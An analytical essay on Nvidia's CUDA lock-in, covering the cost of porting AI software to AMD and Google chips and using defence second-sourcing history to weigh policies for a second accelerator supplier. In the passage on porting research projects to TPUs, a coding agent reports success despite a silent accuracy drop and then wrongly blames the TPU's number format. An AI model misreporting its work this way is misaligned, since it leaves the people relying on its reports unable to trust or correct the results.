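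Intel kept the x86 instruction set from one generation to the next, so AMD and Cyrix had a stable target. Accelerator makers change theirs more freely. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) points out that AMD's MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X before it, so AMD needs separate kernels for each. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, stays much closer to its predecessor. A customer that tuned its own kernels for AMD's last chip may have to repeat much of the work for the next one.

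### Four ways to move

The work depends on how much of the original software the customer can keep:

| What the customer keeps | Example | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| The finished program | PC software on AMD's 386 | Almost nothing |
| The finished CUDA program | ZLUDA on an AMD GPU | Find out whether it runs, and how fast |
| The CUDA source code | AMD's HIP | Recompile, retune and test |
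| The framework program | PyTorch on an AMD GPU or a TPU | Replace parts that assume Nvidia, then compare results |
| Only the mathematics | New kernels | Write, tune and test |

The easiest way to move a program built from standard parts is to use a framework that supports several chips, because the chip's maker supplies the kernels. Problems arise when parts of the program assume an Nvidia GPU or when the framework runs differently on the new chip. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) explains that PyTorch/XLA, the older way of using PyTorch on TPUs, collects a series of operations and compiles them together. If the matrices change size, it may recompile everything, making some steps tens of times slower. It may also use the computer's CPU for operations the TPU can't do. Neither produces an error message, so engineers have to measure speed and check which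 processor is doing the work.

HIP is AMD's counterpart to CUDA, with functions that closely match Nvidia's. AMD's tools can translate CUDA source code into HIP automatically, and Zhang and colleagues report that most programs then run with little manual work. They may run slowly, though. Nvidia's GPUs carry out calculations in groups of 32 that move in step, while the MI350X uses groups of 64, so code that assumes 32 can waste part of each group. (The MI455X uses 32, which removes this difference.)

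Meta's engineers, who wrote most of that paper, found a larger problem in a kernel that counts invalid entries in a table. Each thread, or stream of calculation, added its errors to one shared counter. The MI350X consists of eight smaller chips that have to coordinate whenever they update the same number. As the share of invalid entries rose from zero to 20 per cent, the kernel's running time rose 8.5-fold on the MI350X but only 3.3-fold on the B200. The engineers changed the kernel so that each block of 1,024 threads added up its own errors first and updated the counter once. At 20 per cent, this made the kernel more than four times as fast on the MI350X, and faster than on the B200. A translator that converts CUDA line by line would not make that change.

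A compatibility layer runs the finished CUDA program without its source code, which makes it the closest equivalent to what AMD's 386 offered. The best known, ZLUDA, translates a program's instructions and its calls to Nvidia's libraries while the program runs. It began in 2020 as a way to run CUDA programs on Intel hardware. AMD paid for a version for its own GPUs, then stopped paying in 2024 and made the developer, Andrzej Janik, rebuild the code it had funded. Janik found another sponsor but lost that one too, and by July 2026 ZLUDA was a weekend project again, according to Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release*. ZLUDA's *Quick start* warns users that it "will likely not work with your application yet", so a company could hardly rely on it for an emergency move to AMD.

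Rewriting kernels takes the most work but can give the best results. Many companies write them in Triton, a language that compiles for both Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, but the settings still need tuning. Zhang and colleagues changed the tile settings, the order of the work and one mathematical shortcut in a Triton kernel. This cut the time for its forward calculation on AMD's MI350X from 1.47 milliseconds to 0.59, faster than on Nvidia's B200.

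### What Nvidia's licence forbids

Nvidia's licence limits the use of compatibility layers. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026) bars users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling the output of CUDA's tools for the purpose of "translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* notes that this ban had been in the online terms since 2021, and that Nvidia later added it to the files installed with CUDA 11.6 and newer versions.

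The clause concerns what CUDA's tools produce, such as a compiled program. The licence leaves customers all rights in their applications, so a company that translates its own source code into HIP starts from something it owns. But under another clause, customers may use the tools to develop applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". Nvidia might argue that this also restricts a company that develops a program with CUDA and then moves it to AMD chips. The company could reply that it uses AMD's tools to build the AMD version.

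Copyright raises a separate issue, because a replacement for CUDA has to offer functions that programs can call in the same way. The US Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), after Google copied about 11,500 lines of Java code for Android. These lines named the functions and defined how to call them, and Google wrote its own code to carry them out. The court ruled by six votes to two that the copying was fair use, a defence against copyright infringement. It did not decide whether copyright covers such an interface.

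The ruling in Google v. Oracle helps anyone who reimplements CUDA's interface with new code, much as the microcode ruling helped chipmakers that wrote their own microcode. The court gave weight to the years programmers had invested in learning Java, and programmers have made a similar investment in CUDA. But the court also found that Android was not a market substitute for Oracle's product, whereas a CUDA replacement from AMD would compete directly with Nvidia's. Fair use is also no defense to breach of contract or patent infringement.

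No court appears to have ruled on Nvidia's translation clause, or on whether reimplementing CUDA is fair use. Customers have good reason not to bring the first case, because Nvidia can terminate the licence of any customer that takes part in a lawsuit against it over the software, and the customer must then stop using CUDA. A company that still runs most of its work on Nvidia's chips would risk far more by suing than it could gain from a translation layer.

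### How well the moved software runs

The best evidence on training comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's B200 on ten of Meta's recommendation models, which predict what users will click on. With equal numbers of chips and the same batch sizes (the number of examples processed at once), the MI350X averaged 101 per cent of the B200's speed, ranging from 82 to 130 per cent across the models. For one model, tuning the kernels and using the MI350X's larger memory made training 1.5 times as fast as it was just after the model was moved to that chip. Meta now trains such models on tens of thousands of MI350X chips.

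Other buyers can draw only limited conclusions from this paper. Meta and AMD employees wrote it, and AMD has an interest in the result. Meta also runs its B200s at 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000, to allow air cooling, so other companies' B200s may be faster. Most importantly, large language models depend more heavily than recommendation models on ordinary matrix multiplication. The MI350X was weakest at this, taking 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as the B200. The engineers have trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350X chips but left the performance results for a later paper.

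In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) ran language models on AMD's and Nvidia's chips by replaying recorded sessions of AI coding agents. The results from August 2026 varied greatly with the model and with the serving software, which schedules users' requests. Two such programs, vLLM and SGLang, are open source and support both companies' chips, while a third, ATOM, is AMD's own.

| Model | AMD's MI355X compared with Nvidia's chips |
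|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Matched the B200 on cost until 21 August, when improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead |
| Kimi K3 | With ATOM, cheaper for part of the range than Nvidia's GB300 with vLLM |
| GLM 5.3 | With SGLang, up to 5 times more expensive; with ATOM, cheaper than the GB300 for part of the range |
| Qwen3.5 | With SGLang, more than 20 times behind when each user gets 90 tokens (pieces of text) a second |

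A twentyfold gap probably comes mostly from software, because the chips have similar peak speeds and memory bandwidths. In one case the cause was a single missing function. Until version 7.14, AMD's software could not copy many pieces of data between the GPU and main memory in one batch, so storing parts of long conversations outside the GPU was inefficient.

AMD's ATOM software often did much better than the open-source software, but Quilici and colleagues say most AI laboratories don't want it because it is missing too many features. Results for another model, MiniMax M3, also depended on the kind of work. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that AMD had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on that model. A month later, Quilici and colleagues found AMD far behind on long conversations, and blamed its managers for rewarding engineers only for tuning short, single requests. A buyer therefore has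 to test a second supplier's chips on its own work, and retest them as that work changes.

### Several kinds of chip in one laboratory

Anthropic uses AMD's MI355X for its Claude models, along with chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. In July 2026 AMD announced that Anthropic would also install up to two gigawatts of the newer MI450 series to train and run Claude, with the first gigawatt starting in the first half of 2027. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said that having different hardware "lets us map the right workloads to the right hardware".

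According to Shan and colleagues, Brown has also described using Claude to get Anthropic's software for running the model working on AMD's chips over a weekend. If so, a frontier laboratory can get a first version running within days. But making software fast and reliable enough for millions of users is a much bigger job than getting it to work, and training a model is harder than running one. Both companies also have a financial interest in the move seeming easy, since Anthropic sells Claude as a programming tool and AMD has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Their agreement includes several years of joint engineering, partly to tune Anthropic's work for AMD's GPUs, which suggests that they expect much to remain after a first version runs.

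Meta uses GPUs from Nvidia and AMD as well as its own accelerator, MTIA. It reports that more than 60 per cent of the models it runs for users, weighted by resource use, are compatible with AMD's GPUs. Its engineers write down tuning methods as instructions for AI agents, so that they don't have to solve the same problem separately on each chip. The method that fixed the shared counter on the MI350X also worked on MTIA, where adding up results locally made some kernels about ten times as fast.

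Training is harder to move, partly because it requires chips to exchange results so often. AMD's MI350X initially took twice as long as Nvidia's chips to exchange data, but engineers at AMD and Meta cut the gap to between 10 and 15 per cent. Companies also train many more trial versions of a model than they release, so they cannot tune each one by hand.

### AI systems that write and port kernels

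If AI agents could reliably port any program to other chips, CUDA would lock in very few customers. The evidence that they can do this is stronger for single kernels than for whole training runs, and a correct kernel may still be slow.

*AMDKernelVault* (2026) tested whether models could turn PyTorch operations into HIP kernels. Code from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, compiled 75.5 per cent of the time but was correct only 24 per cent of the time. A much smaller model reached 34 per cent correctness after training on AMD kernels. Newer models would probably do better. Translating existing CUDA code seems easier, since the model can follow the original. *Kaizen* (2026) reports 79 per cent correctness for translations into OpenMP and up to 81.7 per cent for kernels in SYCL, both of which work on several makers' chips.

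*FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) found that AI-written kernels usually ran more slowly than the best human ones, often at less than half the speed. In the one matrix task where they did well, some agents had called Nvidia's cuBLAS library, which is sensible on an Nvidia GPU but doesn't help a customer move to another company's chips. The agents also failed to use the newest matrix instructions on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and they may find the instructions for a less common chip even harder to learn.

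With expert guidance, agents can do much better. At Meta, they improved more than 80 per cent of the dozens of kernels they worked on. One kernel had run half as fast on AMD's chip as on the B200. An agent found that many threads were updating the same numbers and rewrote the kernel. The new version ran 15 to 20 per cent faster on AMD's chip than the kernel did on the B200, and it sped up the whole training run by 25 per cent. The system rejected any new kernel whose results differed too much from the original's.

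Sun and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, move ten whole PyTorch research projects from an Nvidia GPU to a TPU. Eight still worked as intended. The median project cost $9.74 in AI use and took under two hours of the agent's time, though people had to step in 2.4 times on average. Of 70 attempts to run the projects, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message.

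One silent failure appeared only when the agent spread training across four TPU chips. Training software often limits the size of each correction to a model, so that a few odd examples don't change it too much. The original program averaged the corrections from all the examples and then applied the limit, but the four-chip version applied the limit on each chip before averaging. Suppose the limit is 1 and the chips compute corrections of 4, 0, 0 and 0. The original program would average them to 1, which is within the limit. The four-chip version would first reduce the 4 to 1, so the average would be only 0.25.

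The model's accuracy fell from 86.53 to 84.89 per cent, enough to erase the training method's advantage. The agent reported success, and when asked about the drop, it blamed the TPU's number format. The format could not be the cause, because the same program used it on one TPU chip and matched the GPU's result. The agent had not been told to compare its results with the GPU's in this test, and doing so would probably have exposed the problem. Still, an error that appears only with several chips is worrying for a laboratory that trains on many thousands.

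These studies cover different parts of the problem:

| Evidence | Correctness | Speed | Full training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AMDKernelVault* | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Kaizen*'s translation figures | Yes | No | No |
| *FlashInfer-Bench* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for recommendation models |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for small models |

None of them shows an agent moving the training of a frontier language model from one maker's chips to another's. Better checking tools might help. *LARK* (2026), which uses the proof checker Lean to reason about AI-written kernels, took at most 39 person-days to extend to CUDA. Its HIP version needed about a third as much new text, because the two versions share most of the underlying model of the chip. But LARK checks kernels, so it might not catch a mistake in how chips combine their results.

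Agents also need chips to test their code on. Shan and colleagues say that AMD's software teams have less than a tenth of the computing capacity that Nvidia's have, and that agents make the shortage worse because one engineer can run dozens of them. If so, AI has shifted some of AMD's problem from hiring programmers to finding GPUs. Nvidia can use the same agents to improve CUDA, so they do not automatically close the gap between the two companies' software.

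### Who is still locked in

Industry analysts disagree about how much of CUDA's advantage will last. In SiliconANGLE's *AI hardware competition heats up at AMD Advancing AI* (2026), Bob O'Donnell argued that AI translation and Triton were making CUDA matter less. Sarbjeet Johal replied that AMD could not build in one or two years what Nvidia had built in eighteen years of work on its libraries. Both can be right, because a customer that can afford to write the missing libraries itself depends much less on Nvidia's.

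For a frontier laboratory, moving software to another maker's chips is expensive, but the cost is small compared with what it spends on chips. Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million a year on engineers and test machines to support a second maker's accelerators, which do the same work for 10 per cent less. It saves money once it spends more than $500 million a year on work that it can move. Anthropic's commitments are hundreds of times that size. Such a laboratory remains tied to Nvidia mainly because its most demanding training run may take months to adapt and verify. It can shorten that delay by keeping a working version of its software for another maker's chips, but it must update that version whenever its models or the chips change.

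A small buyer that spends $5 million a year on accelerators would save only $500,000 at the same discount, so it could not pay for a kernel team, but it may not need one. If it rents chips to run a popular open model, AMD, Google or volunteers have probably already done most of the porting, and the buyer can compare prices and speeds before switching. If it trains small models with standard PyTorch, an agent may be able to move them to other chips for a few dollars, plus some careful testing by the buyer's staff.

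The companies most tied to Nvidia are probably those that have their own CUDA kernels or use specialised Nvidia libraries, but have too few engineers to replace them. In the 1990s, AMD could make its chip compatible once, and every PC owner benefited. Fixes to AMD's shared libraries also help everyone, but AMD cannot fix code that a customer keeps private.

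## Requiring or paying for a second supplier

IBM could insist on a second maker of Intel's chips because it was spending its own money and could buy elsewhere. A government that wanted a second supplier of AI accelerators would have to require one by rule or subsidize one, and other buyers would own most of the chips affected. The best evidence on such policies comes from the US military, which used second sources for engines and missiles in the 1980s, when it no longer dominated the market for integrated circuits.

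### Fighter engines

In the late 1970s, only Pratt & Whitney made the engine for the F-15 fighter, and the new F-16 was going to use the same one. The engine was unreliable, and the Air Force and Pratt & Whitney could not agree on who should pay to fix it. *Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel, 2023) explains that the Air Force brought in General Electric, which had put its own money into an alternative. General Electric got 75 per cent of the first order. After that, the Air Force divided each year's order according to the two firms' prices and performance.

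Sullivan (2007), in *Defense Acquisitions*, compared the first four years of this competition with the programme's baseline estimate. Sullivan was testifying for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The engines cost nearly 30 per cent less to buy than estimated, and about 21 per cent less over their whole life.

General Electric's engine was its own design and fitted the same aircraft, so it resembled a compatible rival. For another engine, the F404, the Navy paid Pratt & Whitney to build General Electric's design, which was closer to licensed second-sourcing. Officials told the GAO that the contractors became more responsive, but this kind of competition worked less well because neither firm could win by designing a better engine.

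The Pentagon planned to have two engines for the F-35 as well. Sullivan put the remaining cost of using only Pratt & Whitney's engine at $53.4 billion, and estimated what a second one would add (in billions of 2002 dollars):

| | Order split 70/30 | Order split 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the second design | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Higher production costs | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Extra support | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.6 | 4.5 |
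| Savings needed to break even | 10.3% | 12.3% |

The $4.5 billion is 8.4 per cent of $53.4 billion. The break-even figure is higher mainly because the government would pay the extra costs early and receive most of the savings decades later. By 2010 the GAO had raised its estimate of the extra cost to between $4.5 billion and $5.7 billion, but still thought savings of 10.1 to 12.6 per cent would cover it.

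Pentagon officials doubted that the savings would appear. Ashton Carter, then the head of acquisition, told Congress that the department had not "been able to substantiate those hypothesized savings", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* reports that the department ended the programme to avoid spending another $2.9 billion up front. Because the programme ended, the predicted savings can no longer be tested.

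Pentagon advisory groups in 1998 and 2002 rated the likely savings from a second F-35 engine supplier as marginal but still recommended one, partly to keep aircraft ready to fly and contractors responsive. The F-35 relies on a single engine design, so one fault in it could ground much of the American fighter force. An AI company that runs everything on one maker's chips faces a similar risk.

### The Tomahawk missile

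General Dynamics originally made the Tomahawk's airframe and McDonnell Douglas made its guidance system. The Pentagon's project office wanted two firms that could each build the whole missile. *Dual-Source Procurement in the Tomahawk Program*, a RAND Corporation study by Birkler and Large, reports that neither firm had exclusive rights to the important parts, so the office could threaten to bring in a third company, and the two agreed to teach each other.

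The office guaranteed each firm 30 per cent of the annual order and let them compete for the other 40 per cent. The firms paid for their own tooling and recovered the cost gradually through the price of the missiles. Adding the second producer cost less than 2 per cent of what the office expected to spend on production.

Competition officially began in 1985, but General Dynamics hardly cut its price until McDonnell Douglas underbid it by about 15 per cent in 1987 and won 60 per cent of the order. The average price of a missile fell from $1.04 million in 1985 to $0.56 million in 1989, in 1985 dollars.

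Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because manufacturers' costs fall with practice. To estimate the savings, analysts had to guess what a single producer would have charged. General Dynamics put the savings up to 1987 at $18 million, a Pentagon analysis office at $46 million and the project office at $176 million. Estimates for the whole programme ran from $433 million to $1.5 billion.

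Small differences in the guess about a sole producer's costs have large effects on the estimate. If one analyst assumes that unit cost would have fallen by 13 per cent with each doubling of output, and another assumes 15 per cent, the second analyst's estimate of unit cost is 11 per cent lower after five doublings. That gap is about as large as the savings the F-35 engine needed to break even.

Studies of several missiles disagree too. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) found that all four programmes it examined lost money. Lyon's *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (2000) found no apparent savings for simple missiles, but the average complex missile became cheaper by the seventh year of dual sourcing. His later paper, *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (2006), corrected for how the Pentagon chose which missiles to dual-source,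 often after quality problems, and found that dual sourcing reduced costs significantly.

Accelerators are complex, but Nvidia aims to finish a new data-centre design every year. A company that made copies of one Nvidia chip would not have seven years to become cheaper. A rival such as AMD can apply some of what it learns from one of its own designs to the next, which is another reason to prefer it to a company making licensed copies.

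### What it costs to split an order

The Pentagon's extra production costs come from the learning curve, also called the experience curve. On an 85 per cent curve, a common assumption, unit cost falls by 15 per cent each time a producer's total output doubles. If two firms each make half of an order, each finishes one doubling short of a single firm making the whole order. Each firm's last unit therefore costs about 1.18 times as much (1 ÷ 0.85) as the single firm's last unit would.

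The problem is worse when the second firm starts late. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve*, model a developer that makes the first units under contract and then has to bid against a newcomer for the rest. Suppose the first unit costs $1,000, unit cost falls 15 per cent each time a firm's cumulative output doubles, and the developer has already made 100 units. The developer's next 100 would cost an average of about $310 each, while a newcomer's first 100 would cost an average of about $438 each.

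The developer can therefore bid $437, win the whole order and make $127 on each unit. The newcomer has limited the price but has not produced any units, so the buyer still has only one working factory. To get a second, the buyer must place some orders with the more expensive firm while that firm learns to make the product, which the Pentagon calls an educational buy.

Guaranteeing the second firm a share creates a different problem, because it weakens both firms' incentive to bid low. Harrison (2012), in *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions*, modelled two identical firms bidding to make 100 units. If each is sure of half the order, both bid the highest price allowed, because a lower bid would not win them more units. With a single 60/40 split, the programme costs at least 16 per cent more than the most expensive sole-source contract in the model. Letts and colleagues report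 that some real contractors made more profit by bidding high and accepting the guaranteed smaller share.

Harrison's cheapest way of using two producers was to place small orders with both and then give one all the remaining orders, which leaves the buyer with one supplier again. A government that wants two suppliers to survive has to guarantee each of them enough work to stay in business, but not so much that they stop competing.

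Economists have found that a second supplier is worthwhile only under some conditions. Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, conclude that a second producer often has limited value in defence and can leave society worse off. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* finds that splitting orders sometimes lowers the expected cost, even with learning and entry costs. *Second Sourcing vs. Sole Sourcing with Capacity Investment and Asymmetric Information* adds that a supplier who expects competition later will ask for more at the start. In that model, a second source is more attractive when the buyer expects demand to be high or volatile, as buyers of AI chips have reason to.

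### Why Nvidia's margin changes the result

Harrison assumed that a contractor's profit could not exceed 10 per cent of its costs. That is reasonable for weapons, because the Pentagon can inspect its contractors' costs, but Nvidia's customers cannot inspect Nvidia's. NVIDIA (2025) reported a gross margin of 73.4 per cent for the quarter that ended in October 2025, so goods it sold for $100 cost it about $26.60.

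The table applies the same 18 per cent cost increase to both cases:

| | Weapons maker earning 10% on its costs | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Cost with one producer | $90.90 | $26.60 |
| Cost if two producers split output equally | $107.00 | $31.30 |
| Most that the price could fall without a loss | Nothing | $68.70 |

The weapons buyer gets a lower price only if competition also makes the two firms more efficient, as it may have done with the Tomahawk. Nvidia's customers would gain even if competition cut prices by only a tenth and production cost $4.70 more.

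The actual cost increase could well be smaller. Memory is a large part of an accelerator's cost, and Nvidia's growing experience does not make it cheaper. TSMC also learns from every chip it makes on a process, whoever designed it. A second designer that used TSMC would keep more of this benefit than one that used a different foundry, but would do less to protect supply.

Gross margin excludes research spending, so the cost of a second design has to be counted separately. Designing a 5-nanometre chip costs an estimated $540 million, which would be expensive for one small buyer. But NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026. Even if a rival spent $5 billion a year on chips and software, that would be about 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at that rate.

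These figures also support the critics' best argument, which is that a subsidy might pay companies for work they would have done anyway. Earnings this high give other companies a strong reason to compete with Nvidia without aid, and AMD, Google and Amazon already do.

The best reply is that a second supplier also helps people who don't pay for it. *Dual Sourcing and Resilient Supply Chains* (Gehrig and Stenbacka, 2023) studies a country that depends on gas from one foreign pipeline and can build a terminal for shipped gas. Shipped gas costs more, so the country may never use it, but having the terminal stops the pipeline's owner from charging much more than the world price.

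Suppose a company can sell 100 − *p* units of its product at a price of *p*, and needs one unit of gas for each. The pipeline's owner can supply gas at a cost of 20, and shipped gas costs 40. In the model, the results are:

| | Pipeline only | Pipeline and unused terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Price the company pays for gas | 60 | 40 |
| Price its customers pay | 80 | 70 |
| Company's profit | 400 | 900 |
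| Customers' benefit, after what they pay | 200 | 450 |
| Pipeline owner's profit | 800 | 600 |

The company would pay up to 500 for the terminal. If the terminal cost 600, the company would not build it, even though the company and its customers would together gain 750, so their government would have a reason to help. But if the pipeline's owner were in the same country, its loss of 200 would reduce the total gain to 550, and the terminal would not be worth building.

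Governments may disagree about Nvidia for the same reason. A European government can ignore most of Nvidia's lost profit, while the US government would probably count it. The comparison is imperfect because the model assumes that shipped gas is available in any quantity, whereas AMD could not replace Nvidia's output at short notice. Having software ready for AMD's chips therefore limits Nvidia's prices less than the terminal limits the price of gas.

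### Five policy instruments

Governments could use several instruments, which would produce different kinds of supplier:

| Instrument | Who must act | What buyers would get |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that public buyers must have two qualified suppliers | Government departments, or a legislature if the rule also covers contractors | Mostly independent alternatives |
| Compulsory licensing | A legislature, or a court or competition authority after a case | A licensed second source |
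| Compulsory interoperability | The same bodies | Compatible rivals, or alternatives that are easier to switch to |
| Subsidies and purchase commitments | A legislature and the department that spends the money | Any kind, including a second foundry |
| Limits on exclusive terms | A competition authority or legislature | No new supplier, but existing ones find it easier to sell |

A government can impose procurement rules on its own departments fairly quickly, but it buys too few accelerators to influence Nvidia much. A government that spent $3.6 billion a year would account for about 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales at their mid-2026 rate. It would have more influence if the rules also covered cloud companies that sell it computing. Those companies would then have to test two kinds of accelerator and maintain software for both, and would presumably pass on some of the cost.

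Contractors could satisfy such a rule without making supply much safer. When the Pentagon wanted a second maker of the Tomahawk's navigation unit, Litton, the original maker, would license some critical parts only to another of its own divisions. The Pentagon accepted Litton's Canadian subsidiary. Litton gave examples of its divisions competing in earnest, and having two plants does protect against a fire, but both plants depended on one parent company. A cloud company could similarly comply by listing two resellers of Nvidia's chips, two designers that share a foundry, or an AMD system that it tested once and never bought.

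A better rule would require each supplier to deliver a minimum quantity every year and to run some of the department's real work. The minimum should be small, because a supplier that is sure of a large order has little reason to lower its price.

**Compulsory licensing.** A compulsory licence would most closely copy what Intel gave AMD in 1982. It would cost the government little directly, but the licensee would have to pay for a production version of the chip, and Nvidia would have less reason to develop chips that it had to share. Even for missiles, Lyon considered it an open question whether research incentives would be lost.

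Nvidia could also comply in ways that made the licence worthless. Intel sent AMD its 286 updates late and in the wrong form. Letts and colleagues say that the Pentagon's version of this arrangement, known as leader-follower, often failed because the developer had little reason to help a competitor. Firms learned that being the follower could be more profitable. Letts and colleagues recommend that the government secure rights to the technical data as early as possible and move away from leader-follower contracts.

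The royalty matters just as much. In the Nvidia example above, a licensee's chip would cost $31.30 to make. With the 3 per cent royalty in AMD's contract with Intel, the licensee could break even at a price of about $32.30. A $60 royalty would raise the break-even price to $91.30, so buyers would have a second seller but save hardly anything. A law that required only a "reasonable" royalty would leave the rate to be settled through years of negotiation or litigation.

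**Compulsory interoperability.** A government could instead make Nvidia allow other companies' chips to run CUDA programs or connect to its racks. In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania propose interoperability rules for parts of the AI industry, mainly cloud computing, and compare them to the rules that let people keep their phone number when they change company. For chips, such a rule could cancel the clause in Nvidia's licence that forbids translating CUDA's output for other hardware. This would cost governments little and would not force Nvidia to give away its designs.

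Requiring Nvidia to publish a description of its software would not make programs translated for rival chips run fast. Nvidia could also publish an accurate description and then change the software every year, leaving rivals permanently behind. A regulator would have to decide whether each change was a real improvement or was meant to break compatibility, and few regulators have the engineers to do that.

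Subsidies can pay for things that a rule cannot create, such as factories. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided more than $50 billion for the semiconductor industry and a 25 per cent tax credit for investment in factories. *Reshoring and Restoring* (Achilles, Peinert and Rangel, 2024), a report from an American anti-monopoly campaign group, estimates that a $10 billion factory could receive help worth 75 per cent of its cost.

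They also point out that a company can take the money and do little more than it had already planned. The Act forbids recipients to spend grants on buying back their own shares, but a company can put the grant into a factory and use the money it saves for buybacks. BAE Systems, a defence company, won the Act's first grant, of $35 million, in the same year that its board approved a $1.9 billion buyback.

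A purchase commitment can avoid some of this, because the government pays only for chips that arrive and work. Suppose it promises to buy 100,000 accelerators from a new supplier at $10,000 each. If private buyers want them at that price, the promise costs nothing. If the government has to buy them all and can resell them for only $7,000 each, it loses $300 million. The supplier could still deliver chips that pass the contract's tests but nobody wants to use. Intel believed AMD had done this when it designed peripherals to earn credit.

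Subsidies for memory, packaging and a second foundry look like better protection against shortages than subsidies for another chip designer, because the designers already compete for scarce packaging and memory. Letts and colleagues give a similar warning about weapons contractors that need the same parts.

A regulator could limit exclusive terms, as the FTC did with Intel in 2010 when it banned discounts tied to a customer's share of purchases. The regulator could stop Nvidia from offering similar discounts or from making supply depend on whether a customer buys from rivals. This costs little, doesn't require officials to choose which supplier should succeed, and leaves buyers free to stay with Nvidia.

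A shortage would be the hardest case to police, because Nvidia would not need a written condition if customers believed that buying from AMD would put them at the back of the queue. Sitaraman and Narechania cite reports that Nvidia favours some customers, and suggest that chip designers and foundries could be required to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. This would reduce Nvidia's power over who gets chips, but it would not create another supplier. It is also not obvious what "equally" means when OpenAI orders a million chips and a university orders fifty. Filling the same fraction of each order would give customers a reason to order more than they need.

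Foundries can also lock up supply. Achilles and colleagues cite a report that Apple bought all of TSMC's 3-nanometre output for 2023. They want foundries to follow rules like those for railways and other common carriers, which must serve all customers. Such rules apply before harm occurs, which is their main advantage over slow lawsuits like the European case against Intel.

### Huawei and Intel

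China has gone furthest in supporting a domestic alternative to Nvidia. Achilles and colleagues cite a report that China gave 190 chip companies $1.75 billion in subsidies in 2022. A state investment fund for the industry, set up in 2014, raised a further 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Huawei, the main Chinese designer of accelerators, had about half Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2025. But in the last quarter of that year, it shipped only about 4.5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia shipped worldwide.

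The subsidies cannot take all the credit for Huawei's market share or all the blame for its low output, because American export controls affect both:

| Policy | Effect on demand for Huawei's accelerators | Effect on how many it can make |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese subsidies | Can make them cheaper for buyers | Help pay for factories and research |
| US limits on selling accelerators to China | Make Nvidia's best chips hard to get, so more buyers turn to Huawei | No direct effect |
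| US limits on foundry services and equipment | Make the chips less competitive | Keep Huawei out of TSMC's factories, and Chinese foundries from getting the most advanced machines |

Huawei sells its accelerators mainly in China, where buyers cannot freely choose Nvidia's latest chips. This suggests that restricted competition explains much of the demand, though Huawei may also have few chips left to export. A fall in Huawei's sales after the United States let more Nvidia chips into China would be better evidence that American export controls had supported that demand. This would hold only if Chinese subsidies stayed the same and the Chinese government did not discourage companies from buying the Nvidia chips.

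For a Chinese company that fears losing access to American chips, Huawei's chips are valuable even if they are expensive and slow, because the US government cannot stop Huawei from selling them in China. They offer less to buyers in other countries. If another government copied China's policy while its companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips, its own supplier would probably find fewer customers.

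The United States has mainly funded manufacturing. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. Intel's foundry could protect chip designers against a stoppage at TSMC, whereas adding another American accelerator designer could not.

Intel's foundry business started from a weak position. Achilles and colleagues put its share of foundry revenue at 1 per cent in late 2023, compared with 58 per cent for TSMC and 12 per cent for Samsung. They wanted the government to aim for four independent makers of the most advanced processors, and to give more of its money to the smaller foundries than to TSMC. Their best evidence that the market could support four is the memory industry, where several companies compete even though memory factories cost about as much as processor factories. But memory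 has since become scarce and expensive, so having several manufacturers does not prevent shortages.

Huawei and Intel need different kinds of help. Huawei has customers with few alternatives but cannot use the best factories, while Intel can buy the best machines but has to persuade designers to spend years adapting their chips to its process. A grant or a shareholding pays for Intel's factory but does not cover the designers' costs. *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2025) shows that a buyer can profit from subsidising the entry of several suppliers, but that at most one will be active when suppliers' unrecoverable costs are large. Advanced foundries have some of the largest unrecoverable costs of any industry, so a second one may need public money for a long time.

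### What the law requires

The CHIPS Act pays for factories but does not require Nvidia or AMD to use more than one foundry. Achilles and colleagues therefore proposed a law that would require large chip designers to divide their manufacturing between at least two foundries. They also wanted those designers to buy at least 30 per cent of their chips from factories in the United States. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 also supports factories without setting how many suppliers designers or buyers must use.

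Financial regulators have gone further to address dependence on technology companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to consider whether a contract for an important technology service would make them too dependent on one provider. They must weigh alternatives, such as using several providers, but may still choose one. In Britain, the Treasury can designate companies as critical to the financial system, and regulators can then set resilience standards for them. American banking regulators issued guidance on such risks in 2023.

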